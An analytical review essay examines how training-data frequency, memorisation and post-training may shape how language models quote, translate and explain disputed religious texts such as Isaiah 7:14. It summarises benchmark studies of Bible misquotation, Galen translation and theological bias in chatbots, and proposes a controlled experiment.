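"Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex has to be there or that the speaker has worked out where Alex is. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven existing models handle this ambiguity in "must" and "may". According to the corpus studies it cites, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time in mostly written American English, while "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time.

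The researchers compared a model's internal representation of the word in each sentence with its average representation for each sense. The table gives the share of sentences in which GPT-2's representation was closer to the average for the right sense.

| Sense | Sentence on its own | After a sentence that makes the sense clear |
|---|---|---|
| "May", possibility (common) | 99% | 95% |
| "May", permission (rare) | 26% | 97% |
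| "Must", obligation (common) | 99% | 97% |
| "Must", inference (rare) | 8% | 97% |

GPT-2 nearly always chose the more common sense of a word when it had no context, but this bias disappeared when the context was clear. Pythia, a larger model, did much the same. RoBERTa, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, did well on both senses even without a preceding sentence. GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right, as the models behind chat assistants generally do.

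This is weaker evidence about causes than the training experiments provide. Başar and colleagues didn't alter any model's training, and they had to assume that the models' training data had the same mix of senses as other collections of English. The two columns also come from different sets of sentences. A fairer comparison used sentences from recordings of mothers playing with small children, with and without the few remarks that came before each sentence. Including those remarks raised GPT-2's accuracy on "must" as inference from 26% to 75%, but lowered it on "must" as obligation from 80% to 69%.

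A contested text is in some ways like a sentence without context. People who have studied every word around *almah* in Isaiah 7 still disagree about what it means, so the surrounding verses are unlikely to override a model's default reading the way a clear sentence does for "must". The user's own question might still override that default.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes tests of 31 models with prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as a false statement about a country's capital. Every model was more likely to answer in line with the false claim when it appeared in a coherent passage than when it appeared as a bare sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. A model might therefore explain a verse of Isaiah differently when the user pastes in a page of Jewish commentary than when the user gives only the verse number.

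Frequency can also affect a model through its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim within the prompt can reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. If a web search returns ten pages with "virgin" and one careful article that explains the Hebrew, the model could favor "virgin" because it is repeated more often.

Context does not always override frequency either. The biographies that Tong and colleagues put in their prompts contained all the information needed to answer correctly, yet the earlier training still biased the models towards the wrong person.

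*MenakBERT* (2024) describes a model that adds vowels to Hebrew text, which is usually written without most of them. When the training data included a large share of Bible text, the model made an error in a modern sentence about a whole platoon under fire in a ditch. It gave the word for "whole" the vowels of "Solomon", which is spelled with the same letters. The developers present this as an amusing anecdote, and they left the Bible out of the training data because including it had made results worse.

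*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that models were less resistant to evidence against a learned rule when they had had more exposure to that rule. A model may therefore use a common translation by default and still be fairly easy to move away from it.

### Models trained on religious text

*Theological Bias in AI-Generated and AI-Checked Translations* (Lindsley, 2025) compares the Bible translation choices and theological judgements of models trained on data with a known slant, including data compiled by Jehovah's Witnesses. It also considers models fine-tuned towards a particular theological position. Only a conference abstract appears to be public, and it includes no model names or results, so readers can't assess the findings.

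If a model trained on JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witness texts, wrote "a god" in John 1:1, the cause could be how often that rendering appears in the corpus, the magazine articles defending it, or both.

A finished assistant won't necessarily favour a group just because its training data includes a lot of the group's writing, either. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported on a study in which AI models showed a negative bias towards Jehovah's Witnesses. But Witness text is prominent mainly in the training data for small languages, and post-training may have changed how the models respond to the group.

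Two older projects found little effect from religious training text, though neither aimed to measure how models read disputed passages. *Finding Answers from the Word of God* (2018) compared question-answering models across four English Bible translations and found no significant difference. It scored accuracy, so it would have missed a difference between two equally accurate models that interpreted a contested verse differently. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) found only a little bias in the output of speech recognisers trained on New Testament readings, but transcribing speech leaves little room for interpretation.

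### From invented people to doctrine

The experiments support a claim about wording much better than a claim about doctrine. In an English Bible, "virgin" and "young woman" are alternatives for the same place in Isaiah 7:14, much as two sentence patterns are alternatives for "donate". An English corpus gives a model little evidence for choosing between them apart from frequency and what people have written about the verse, so frequency very likely affects which one a model uses to complete it.

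*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on new facts by repeating a single statement of each. The model could learn to recite a fact without being able to apply it or combine it with others, and eight times as much training didn't help. Training on varied questions and restatements helped more. A model might therefore learn to recite a Bible chapter from a thousand identical copies, but learn what people take the chapter to mean from a hundred sermons that discuss it in different words. If so, the number of copies of a translation is a poor guide to its influence on a model's reading of doctrine, and the commentary on it may matter more.

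Doctrinal disputes also differ from algebra because people write about the disagreement itself. Krestnikov's corpora had no pages discussing a disagreement over whether to multiply the second term. If a model has learned both readings of *almah* from articles about the dispute, frequency might only affect which reading it mentions first, or whether it mentions the dispute unprompted.

Real corpora also contain clues about which translation a passage comes from. A model can predict the KJV's wording after "Behold" and "thee", and a discussion of the Greek after a reference to the Septuagint. It could therefore learn a different rendering for each setting rather than one overall preference. A question about Isaiah 7:14 in casual modern English provides few such clues, so the model's default rendering might depend less on how often each rendering appears overall than on the texts that most resemble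 the question.

The amount and timing of the training differ too. Tong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues took finished models and trained them intensively on sentences about one subject, whereas occurrences of a verse in a pretraining corpus are scattered among trillions of words about other things. Krestnikov trained models from scratch, but on corpora that contained little except the competing answers. He makes no claims about commercial models and calls subjects with competing real-world systems of knowledge an open question, and those subjects clearly include disputes over scripture.

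### The missing experiment

A direct test would train identical models on corpora that differ only in the translation they contain, then ask the models about disputed passages. It would be better to change only the disputed words in one translation than to replace every KJV with an NRSV, since the two differ in thousands of other words and a model might respond to the KJV's old-fashioned English. Corpus A would have "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14 and corpus B would have "young woman", while Matthew 1:23 would be the same in both.

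The researchers would have to make the same change wherever a sermon or article quotes the verse. They couldn't do this to articles about the dispute, because a sentence such as "the Hebrew means 'young woman', not 'virgin'" would become nonsense. They could keep those articles identical in both corpora, then repeat the experiment without them to see how much they affect the results.

Another problem is that if corpus B had the less traditional rendering everywhere, its models might become less traditional in general. A mirrored design like the one Tong and colleagues used would deal with this. With 50 disputed passages, each corpus could have the traditional rendering in 25 and the rival in the other 25, with the two halves swapped between corpora. Neither corpus would then lean further in one direction overall. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how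 much two models differ by chance.

The researchers could also mix the renderings in proportions such as 90 to 10 and 50 to 50, to see whether a model's answers change gradually or flip once one rendering has a majority.

The questions should separate wording from interpretation. For Isaiah, they might include:

- completing the verse from its opening words;
- saying who the mother of Immanuel was, without quoting the verse;
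- saying whether Isaiah predicted a virgin birth.

For Quran 4:34, the researchers could translate the disputed phrase as "strike them" in one corpus and "go away from them" in the other, then ask the model trained on each what a husband may do if the first two steps fail. They could use undisputed passages as controls.

| Completion of the verse | Explanation of the passage | What the result would suggest |
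|---|---|---|
| Differs between the models | Differs in the same way | The rendering carries its reading into answers |
| Differs between the models | Same in both | Models learn the wording separately from the interpretation |
| Same in both | Same in both | Other text outweighs the rendering, or the models learned too little to show a difference |

Giving both models the same post-training and repeating the questions would then show whether any difference survives in an assistant.

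Parts of this are feasible with modest computing power. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes training several models from scratch on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, counting how often facts appeared and saving copies of the models along the way. Krestnikov completed 81 of his runs, using models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, in about 45 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. But those runs were short and the models only had to do maths. A model that can discuss Isaiah coherently needs far more text, and the mirrored design needs at least two such models, preferably several of each.

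Continuing to train an existing model would cost less. *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible*, a thesis on translation from Yucatec Maya into Spanish, used this approach to compare two models under seven conditions with different shares and amounts of Bible text. But for disputed passages, the existing model's training data would probably already include most of the translations, along with centuries of argument about them. If the extra training made no difference, researchers couldn't tell whether frequency was unimportant or the added text was too small an amount to change what the model had already learned.

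Researchers could avoid the problem of prior exposure by inventing a scripture with an ambiguous word and commentaries supporting each reading, because no model could have seen it before. But they would have to write the commentaries themselves, and their choices about how many to write and how often each mentioned the rival reading could determine the result.

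## What recall and translation tests show

Commercial models have almost certainly trained on every major English Bible, so wording from those Bibles could appear both when a model quotes scripture and when it translates from the Hebrew or Greek.

### From repetition to recitation

A model can recite a sentence after training on enough copies of it, but it has to be almost certain of each word, because the probabilities multiply. If a model picks each word of a 25-word verse correctly with probability *p*, it gets the whole verse right with probability *p*²⁵.

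| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of a perfect 25-word verse |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 96.4% | 40% |
| 99.35% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model is more likely to misquote a verse at the points where translations differ, because each wording appears many times in the training data and the model has to keep track of which version it is quoting. This applies to Isaiah 7:14, where some translations have "virgin" and others "young woman," and to the other disputed renderings.

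In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages memorised by Pythia, a family of research models. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of the memorised passages had at least six copies in the training data. They give Bible quotations and software licences as examples of text that models recite because it is repeated so often.

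Other memorised passages had fewer copies and didn't follow an obvious pattern, such as counting upwards. They made up 4.5% of what the smallest model had memorised and 11.3% of what the largest had. Many were legal or liturgical texts, which is odd because prayers and readings should be among the most copied texts. The team checked whether these were common strings that the software had split into tokens in an unusual way, and found evidence against this. They suggest instead that the models memorise slight differences between translations. A version of a familiar prayer would then count as rare because it differed by a word or two.

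This is a conjecture about models with at most 12 billion parameters. If it is right, a larger model may be able to distinguish the RSV's wording of a verse from the NRSV's where a smaller one would mix the two.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested longer passages by giving models 50 tokens and measuring the probability that they would produce the next 50. It lists an exact KJV quotation from Deuteronomy next to lines from speeches by Malcolm X and Barack Obama, apparently as examples of highly memorised text. As a check, the researchers ran the test on four books published after the models' release and found no memorised passages, as they should if the test works.

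Models can also recognise the KJV's phrasing in new prose. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusion in Cormac McCarthy's novels, tested three models on 12 passages that echoed the KJV. The researchers wrote the passages in McCarthy's style and ran the tests within minutes. All three models caught the echo in every passage. But they missed or hedged on a much-discussed allusion in *The Road*, in which critics link the time on the stopped clocks, 1:17, to Revelation 1:17. That allusion relies on a number and shares no words with the verse, so the models were probably matching phrases rather than recalling what critics had written.

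### Quoting a named version

In December 2024 Kaiser published a small test of eleven models. Kaiser asked for exact quotations from a named version in five prompts, and for only the reference of a verse in a sixth. Every model got the reference right.

| Quotation requested | Models that passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| John 3:16, NIV | 10 |
| All of Romans 6, KJV | 10 |
| Lamentations 3:19–24, KJV | 8 |
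| The verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13, KJV | 7 |
| Obadiah 16, NIV | 3 |

Only Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every test. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only one quotation right, John 3:16. For Obadiah, it generated a made-up verse about the destruction of a city.

Ten models recited a whole chapter of the KJV, while eight made errors in a single verse of the NIV. This may be because free copies of the KJV have made its wording more common, but the NIV verse came from Obadiah, which few people quote in any version. The KJV also did better on Second Chronicles, which is nearly as obscure, with seven passes to the NIV's three. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only one verse in each version.

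The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Asked for John 3:16 in the NIV, Llama 3.3 70B wrote "one and only begotten Son". The Greek has a single adjective, *monogenēs*, which the NIV translates as "one and only" and the KJV as "only begotten". Theologians have long argued over which is right, because "begotten" supports the doctrine that the Son comes eternally from the Father. The model's answer combines the two translations and matches neither Bible. The model probably switched from the NIV to the KJV at "only", which ends the NIV's phrase and begins the KJV's.

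Other models also mixed translations. When asked for Obadiah in the NIV, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced text much closer to the ESV. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced most of Romans 6 in the KJV but wrote "in Christ Jesus" in verse 11, as modern versions do, where the KJV has "through Jesus Christ". A reader would have had no sign that the wording came from a different translation.

All these models are now two years old. More recent figures come from YouVersion, a Bible app with more than a billion reported downloads. Its founder, Bobby Gruenewald, said in an interview that even the best model, quoting the most popular versions, "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time", and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time (Christian Today, *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*). These figures are also at least eight months old, since Australian Prayer Network's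 *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026) repeated them on 22 March.

YouVersion doesn't seem to have published its method, so outsiders don't know which models it tested, which verses it asked for, whether the models could search the web, or what counted as a misquotation. Gruenewald acknowledged that some of the errors were only commas or small changes in wording, though he considers those serious. A comma can indeed change a verse's meaning. In Luke 23:43, placing it before or after "today" determines whether Jesus promises the thief paradise that same day, and Jehovah's Witnesses place it differently from most other churches. But most misplaced commas don't change the meaning, and a single percentage counts them together with errors that do.

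It also matters whether the 15% refers to requests or to verses. A model that failed 15% of requests would get all five of Kaiser's quotations right 44% of the time. But those five requests cover 32 verses, and a model that independently misquoted 15% of verses would quote all 32 correctly less than 1% of the time. Three models did so in 2024. YouVersion was therefore probably counting requests, choosing harder verses or marking more strictly, but the figures don't show which.

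Gruenewald discussed the subject again in November, in Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026). According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German summary of the interview, YouVersion is now working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations. Gruenewald worries that small errors, repeated for years, could corrupt carefully translated texts for generations. The summary contains no new error rates.

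A newer test, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the successor to The Gospel Coalition's earlier comparison of AI platforms, evaluated 46 models and found that AI outperforms humans on multiple-choice questions about the Bible. This doesn't measure recall, because a model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to reproduce the verse.

The errors reported for the Quran are cruder. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models, especially open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers. This finding doesn't show whether models favor Saheeh International or *The Clear Quran* when they quote in English.

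The Bible tests also don't show which version a model would use by default, because Kaiser's prompts named the version. The tests measured only whether a model could produce the NIV on request.

### Hebrew in, English Standard Version out

In early trials for *Computational Discovery of Chiasmus in Ancient Religious Text*, McGovern, Sirin and Lippincott (2025) found that some large language models tended to answer Hebrew passages with published English translations, such as the ESV, word for word. This was one reason they decided against using such models to search the Hebrew Bible for chiasmus, a mirror-like arrangement of matching elements. A user who distrusts English translators and asks a chatbot for a new translation of the Hebrew might therefore get an existing one.

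The paper devotes one sentence to these exact matches with published translations, and it names no models and gives no counts. The matches could have occurred in half the passages or in only a few famous ones. Still, an exact match over a whole passage is hard to explain except by memory, because two translators working independently almost never choose all the same words.

If a model did this with Isaiah 7:14, it would present the ESV's "virgin" as though it were a new translation of *almah*. A user who had turned to the Hebrew to avoid relying on English translations would receive wording from one of them without being told its source. McGovern and colleagues also inferred that the models had probably trained on online commentaries that discuss chiasmus, so a model that seemed to be analysing a passage might be repeating what scholars had said about it. The same could happen with commentary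 on a disputed noun.

One way to avoid such contamination is to test a model on a text that nobody has translated.

### Sixty translations of Galen

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Each model translated ten passages from each of two works, making 60 translations in total. *On Mixtures* explains Galen's theory of bodily qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a huge book of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, and has never appeared in English.

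Specialists then marked the translations without knowing which model had produced them. At least two specialists reviewed each translation and settled every disagreement by discussion. A minor error counted as 1 penalty point, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 25. The team scaled the total to the passage's length and subtracted it from 100. In a 250-word passage, for example, one critical error lowers the score by 10 points.

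| | *On Mixtures* | *Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| Published English translations | Two | None |
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 83.4 |
| Average | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Average without the two hardest drug passages | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |

Two of the drug passages account for most of the 15.3-point gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the models depended on the published translations. In each of those two, at least 40% of the words were rare, meaning that they appeared fewer than 50 times in a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek. No other passage had more than 24% rare words. All three models did badly on both passages, and GPT-5 made 13 critical errors in one and scored zero on it. The gap shrinks to 3.8 points without these two passages, and to 2.1 without a third difficult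 one as well.

The models mostly failed on the names of minerals and plants. Even specialists aren't sure what some of these words mean, but others have plain English equivalents that an expert would know. Across the ten drug passages, the share of rare words correlated with quality at −0.97. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation is −0.71.

So current models can translate ordinary expository Greek nearly as well when no English translation exists as when one does. But even without the three hardest passages, the models made eight critical errors in 21 translations of the drug book, against five in 30 of *On Mixtures*. The researchers also chose which passages to leave out after seeing the results, although the count of rare words gives them an independent reason for the choice. And the drug book isn't wholly untranslated, because the nineteenth-century edition they used prints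 a Latin version along with the Greek.

The models also showed signs of remembering published translations. BLEU, a standard automatic measure, counts the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation. The models averaged 33.3 on *On Mixtures*, which has published translations, and 17.1 on the drug book. Leaving out the hard passages barely changed the difference, even though specialists judged the remaining translations of the two works almost equally good.

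This is partly because *On Mixtures* had two reference translations, which gave each phrase two chances to match, while the drug book had only one, which a member of the team wrote for the study. The models weren't reciting either published translation, since their BLEU scores against each one alone stayed between 13 and 36, and the team would expect more than 50 from word-for-word copying. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that memorisation probably plays some role, but that the evidence isn't enough to tell how much.

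The models' wording was also closer to Ian Johnston's published translation in about 70% of comparisons on the measures that count shared words. His version may have been more common in the training data, or he may translate more literally, in which case any literal translation would resemble his. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Familiar patterns in Greek and Pali

A translation can influence a model even when the model doesn't recite it. *Echoes of Antiquity* (Ströbel and Maier, 2025) compared published English translations of Greek history and epic poetry with new ones by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking at features including the range of vocabulary and which words tend to occur together. The models often reproduced the dominant patterns of earlier translations. Human translators shared some conventions but also found their own solutions,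 especially in poetry.

Ströbel and Maier describe this as work in progress. They attribute the convergence to frequent patterns in the training data, which is plausible but hard to check. Post-training that rewards safe, conventional English could have a similar effect.

Whatever the cause, convergence makes agreement between models less informative. Someone who asks three assistants to translate the Greek of Romans 5:12 and gets "in whom all sinned" from none of them may feel that three independent translators have ruled it out. If all three learned from the same few modern versions, their agreement adds little to the evidence from those versions. The versions are probably right about Romans 5:12, but the user would get the same false reassurance about Isaiah.

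The largest of these studies concerns Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Máté Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate 15,493 passages and looked for ways to predict which translations needed an expert's attention. One of his predictors, source novelty, uses only the Pali. It combines four measurements:

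novelty = (rare words + rare letter sequences − repeated formulas − similarity to the closest other passages) / 4

Each measurement is in standard deviations from the average passage. A passage one standard deviation above average in both kinds of rarity, and one below average in formulas and similarity, would have a novelty of 1.

Translations of high-novelty passages failed more often, which agrees with the Galen results. But selecting passages by novelty missed many errors, since a model can also make mistakes on easy passages. Having stronger models score the translations without seeing a human version worked better. Reviewing the riskiest 10% by that score caught 81.6% of the major errors that a panel of models had identified using a published translation.

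Source novelty measures how unusual a passage is within the Pali canon, not how new it is to the model. Every passage in the study already had an English translation by the monk Bhikkhu Sujato, freely available online. A formula that recurs hundreds of times in Pali also recurs in English translations. A model might handle such a formula well because it had learned the Pali or because it had memorised the English, and source novelty would be low in both cases.

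Using models as judges also causes a problem with contested words. Metzger notes that the choice of English for terms such as *dukkha*, often translated "suffering", affects how readers understand Buddhist doctrine. A judge that learned the same customary English as the translator is unlikely to flag it. Metzger's method is meant to separate errors from legitimate variation, so accepting "suffering" is the intended result, but his error rates therefore can't show how strongly the models favour the word.

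### Ability and habit

The Galen study is good evidence that models can translate unaided, and the ESV appearing in response to Hebrew is weaker evidence that they still follow a familiar version where one exists. Human translators also do both. Many know that the Hebrew of Psalm 23 may mean only "the darkest valley", and some still write "the valley of the shadow of death" because readers expect it.

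Good scores on Galen are limited evidence of how models handle scripture. *On Mixtures* has two English translations, both published since 2018. Isaiah has dozens, with centuries of sermons and commentary that quote them, so remembered wording should have a far stronger influence. This is consistent with the experiments on verbs and invented people, in which added repetition shifted a model's preferences.

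A researcher could look for the habit by altering the source text. If the Hebrew of Isaiah 7:14 named the child Daniel and the model still wrote "Immanuel", it would be reciting. As with *nipote*, the researcher could also put *almah* into a new sentence, such as one about a woman drawing water. If the model wrote "young woman" there but "virgin" in Isaiah, "virgin" would not be coming from what it had learned about the noun in general. The model might be reproducing English Bibles, or it might have learned from Christian commentary to treat this passage as special. Further tests would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

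Quality scores don't show which reading a model favors, because they count errors and a defensible reading isn't an error. Galen's *pepsis* can mean "concoction" or "digestion", and his *energeia* can mean "activity" or "function". When specialists accept either sense of *energeia* in a passage, a model that always picks "function" and one that always picks "activity" can both score 100.

The same translation of scripture could get different scores depending on who marked it. A panel that accepted both "virgin" and "young woman" would deduct nothing for either. A panel of Hebraists convinced that *almah* doesn't mean "virgin" might mark that reading as a critical error, and a panel of conservative evangelicals might do the same for "young woman".

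Automatic measures replace the panel with a reference translation, and they can reward the wrong thing if, for example, that reference is the ESV's "the virgin shall conceive and bear a son".

| Invented model translation | Reading | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the young woman shall conceive and bear a son" | Differs from the ESV | 7 of 9 |
| "the virgin will become pregnant and have a son" | Same as the ESV | 5 of 9 |

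The translation with the rival reading scores higher because it matches the ESV everywhere except at the disputed word. BLEU is more elaborate than a count of single words but has the same weakness.

To learn a model's default translation of a disputed word, a researcher would have to record how the model translates that word and ask more than once, because a single answer can't reliably distinguish a model that writes "virgin" nineteen times in twenty from one that always does. Zainaldin and colleagues didn't examine how much a model's translations vary between attempts. Their prompt also asked for only the translation, without explanations, so a model that had learned both senses of *energeia* could give only one.

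## What deployed assistants say about disputed passages

Zainaldin and colleagues asked their models only to translate Galen, but someone who asks a chatbot about a verse usually gets an explanation. That explanation may depend on post-training, the app's instructions and a web search as well as the training text. Since 2025, several teams have put religious questions to deployed assistants. Most work for or with religious organisations, so their standpoint matters when they judge an answer.

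### Answers with one view or several

*AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots answer questions on which churches disagree. The Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology produced this pilot study with its publisher, Bible Society, a British charity that promotes the Bible. The team asked six questions. Three concerned biblical theology and three asked for an explanation of specific verses, according to *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (Creighton, 2026). One question was about the Bible's teaching on equality between the sexes, and another asked what Exodus 3–4 means "in my context" (Rees Green, *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*). The researchers also disguised their location to see whether a chatbot would give different theological answers to a user in another country.

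Accounts of the study differ on how many products it covered. The report's summary mentions four Bible apps, and Rees Green also counts four. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists five products: ChatGPT, Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat. The last four are Bible apps, so the researchers most likely tested those and ChatGPT. That would also fit Creighton's description of "secular- and Christian-themed" chatbots and the emphasis on dedicated Bible apps in the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics*.

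The team graded how each answer handled matters such as the biblical author's intent, the literary content and the passage's application to life. They found "a clear leaning towards evangelical theologies" and usually a conservative approach to sexuality. According to Christian Today, they also found that the chatbots regularly presented one approach as definitive and seldom mentioned historical, sacramental or tradition-based readings. This is the best evidence so far that assistants give a default reading without telling the user that others exist.

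This evidence is limited, since six questions to five products give only 30 answers per location, and whether an answer "leans evangelical" depends partly on which theologians read it. Bible Society is also developing its own AI Bible tool, so it has some incentive to find faults in existing ones.

The Gospel Coalition judged answers by a very different standard in the benchmark it published in September 2025. It put seven questions often typed into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?", to the free versions of seven platforms. Seven scholars graded the answers out of 100, among them Peter Williams, who sits on the committee that oversees the ESV. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly agreed with the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the Coalition's own Foundation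 Documents and other historic Protestant confessions. A Catholic answer could presumably reach 65 but might not reach 80.

"What is the gospel?" had an average score of 66. None of the other six questions averaged above 57, so the average answer to each fell short of the Creed. DeepSeek scored highest overall, just ahead of Perplexity. Meta's Llama scored lowest, and its answers were about a third as long as the others'.

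This scoring seems to penalise assistants for mentioning other views. The Coalition found Gemini's answers fairly consistent with the Creed but complained that "hedging from other religious and nonreligious perspectives" would make Christianity look like one option among many. Kurlberg and colleagues, however, criticised chatbots for leaving alternatives out. An assistant that gave both "virgin" and "young woman" for Isaiah 7:14 might satisfy them but not the Coalition, so a low score in the Coalition's benchmark doesn't show that an assistant handles contested texts badly.

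### Choosing among equally valid answers

A model's default is easier to detect when every possible answer is correct. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which accept one another as valid but often disagree about what the law requires. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), by Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, tested 26 models on questions that included 800 multiple-choice items in Arabic for which all four answers were correct, one for each school.

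In one question, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi school considers the marriage valid, though her guardian may object, while the other three schools consider it invalid. The researchers hid the names of the schools, shuffled the answers, and told the model to reply with a letter. An unbiased model would choose each school's answer about 25% of the time.

| Model | Reported result |
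|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nearly even across the four schools |
| GPT-5.1 | Hanbali 35.6% of the time |
| Models specialised in Arabic | Hanafi 32% to 33% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The only model whose preference passed the strictest statistical test |

These results are inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far a model's choices are from an even split among the four schools. For each school, they squared the difference between the actual and expected number of choices and divided it by the expected number, then added the four results. With 26 models, one or two would probably look biased by chance at the usual threshold, so they raised it to about 14.9.

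Claude Opus 4.5 passed, with 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer for 35.6% of 800 questions, it did so about 285 times, compared with 200 in an even split. Its statistic would then be at least 48, however it divided the other answers, and it should have passed easily. The Arabic models' preference of 32% to 33% would also be enough to pass. Either these percentages come from far fewer than 800 answers, or the published figures contain a mistake. The finding that models differ may well still hold after a correction, but the sizes of the preferences are uncertain.

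An even split among the schools can also mislead, because the researchers shuffled the answers and a model that always chose "A" would appear perfectly balanced. Gemini 3 Flash got 89% of the ordinary questions on Islamic law right, so it is clearly competent in the subject, but it could still have chosen answers by something unrelated to the schools, such as their length. More accurate models tended to have weaker preferences, with a correlation of −0.38.

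Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models favour Hanafi answers because the models learned from sources in the Gulf, which the researchers describe as mainly Hanafi. This seems doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are traditionally Hanbali and the Maliki school is strong in the Emirates and Kuwait. The Hanafi school is the largest worldwide and is found mainly in Turkey and in Central and South Asia. If training text explains the preference, the school's size or its long use in Ottoman law may be a better guess than Gulf sources.

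These questions are about legal rulings, not translations, and they force a choice that an ordinary conversation wouldn't. In a chat about the woman and her guardian, an assistant could explain all four positions without revealing which one it would have picked.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, found stable defaults in open conversation, though on a subject unrelated to translation. They simulated a user who had belonged to one religion for life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. They tested 20 models on all 182 possible moves between 14 religions or non-religious positions. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

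On average, the models encouraged people to join Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í Faith more than to leave them. The reverse was true of atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The pattern held when the researchers rephrased the question. Most of the team work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and Latter-day Saints were one of the 14 groups studied. The study comes from a consortium of several universities. An apostle of the Church gave the keynote at the consortium's launch, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*.

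### Can training text explain the differences?

The idea that a chatbot repeats whichever tradition writes the most predates all these studies. Christianity Today predicted in 2023 that "prolific Presbyterians will win over the quiet Quakers" in Bible chatbots. Evangelicals have been prolific online, and the magazine has also reported that they created the most visited Bible websites and the highest-ranked mobile Bible apps. The Gospel Coalition attributes the high scores on "What is the gospel?" to the large amount of good text online that agrees with the Creed.

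The Coalition's benchmark team found large differences between AI platforms. In slides hosted by the G20 Interfaith Forum, the team wrote that it had predicted little variation because the platforms share technology, data and hardware. If assistants are trained on similar text, frequency in that text can't explain why their answers differ, so something else must have contributed.

Israelsen and colleagues reason in much the same way. They divided the variation in their scores into parts.

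| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which religions the user was leaving and joining | 30.2% |
| Which model replied | 14.8% |
| Particular models treating particular religions differently | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

The choice of model therefore accounted for about 36% of the variation. The team considers this too much to come from pretraining data alone and suspects that post-training plays a crucial role.

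Training text could still be the main cause, because the companies' corpora may not be very similar. The Gospel Coalition describes the training content as "essentially identical", but it didn't measure any of it. Wettig and colleagues found that religion's share of the same collection of web pages could range from 3.2% to 8.1%, depending on which common filters were used. Two companies could therefore start from the same web and still train on quite different religious text.

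Small differences between corpora could also have large effects. Suppose one of two renderings of a verse appeared in 55% of its plain quotations in the first company's corpus and 45% in the second's. If both models always produced the likelier rendering, they would translate the verse differently. This would matter most where the two renderings are almost equally common. If one were five times as common as the other, only a very different corpus would reverse the result.

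A defender could also point out how much the models have in common. In the study of conversion advice, about 59% of the variation connected with religion was common to all the models, and the rest came from differences in how particular models treated each religion. All six models that the team examined most closely favoured Catholicism, and nearly all disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. Shared training text could produce this pattern, with post-training adding each company's variations.

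But a shared pattern can have other causes. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological costs that former members report. A model could give this warning because it had learned that leaving the group is hard, regardless of how often its training data praised or criticized Witness doctrine. Developers may also have trained their models in similar ways to be careful about groups that exert strong control over members.

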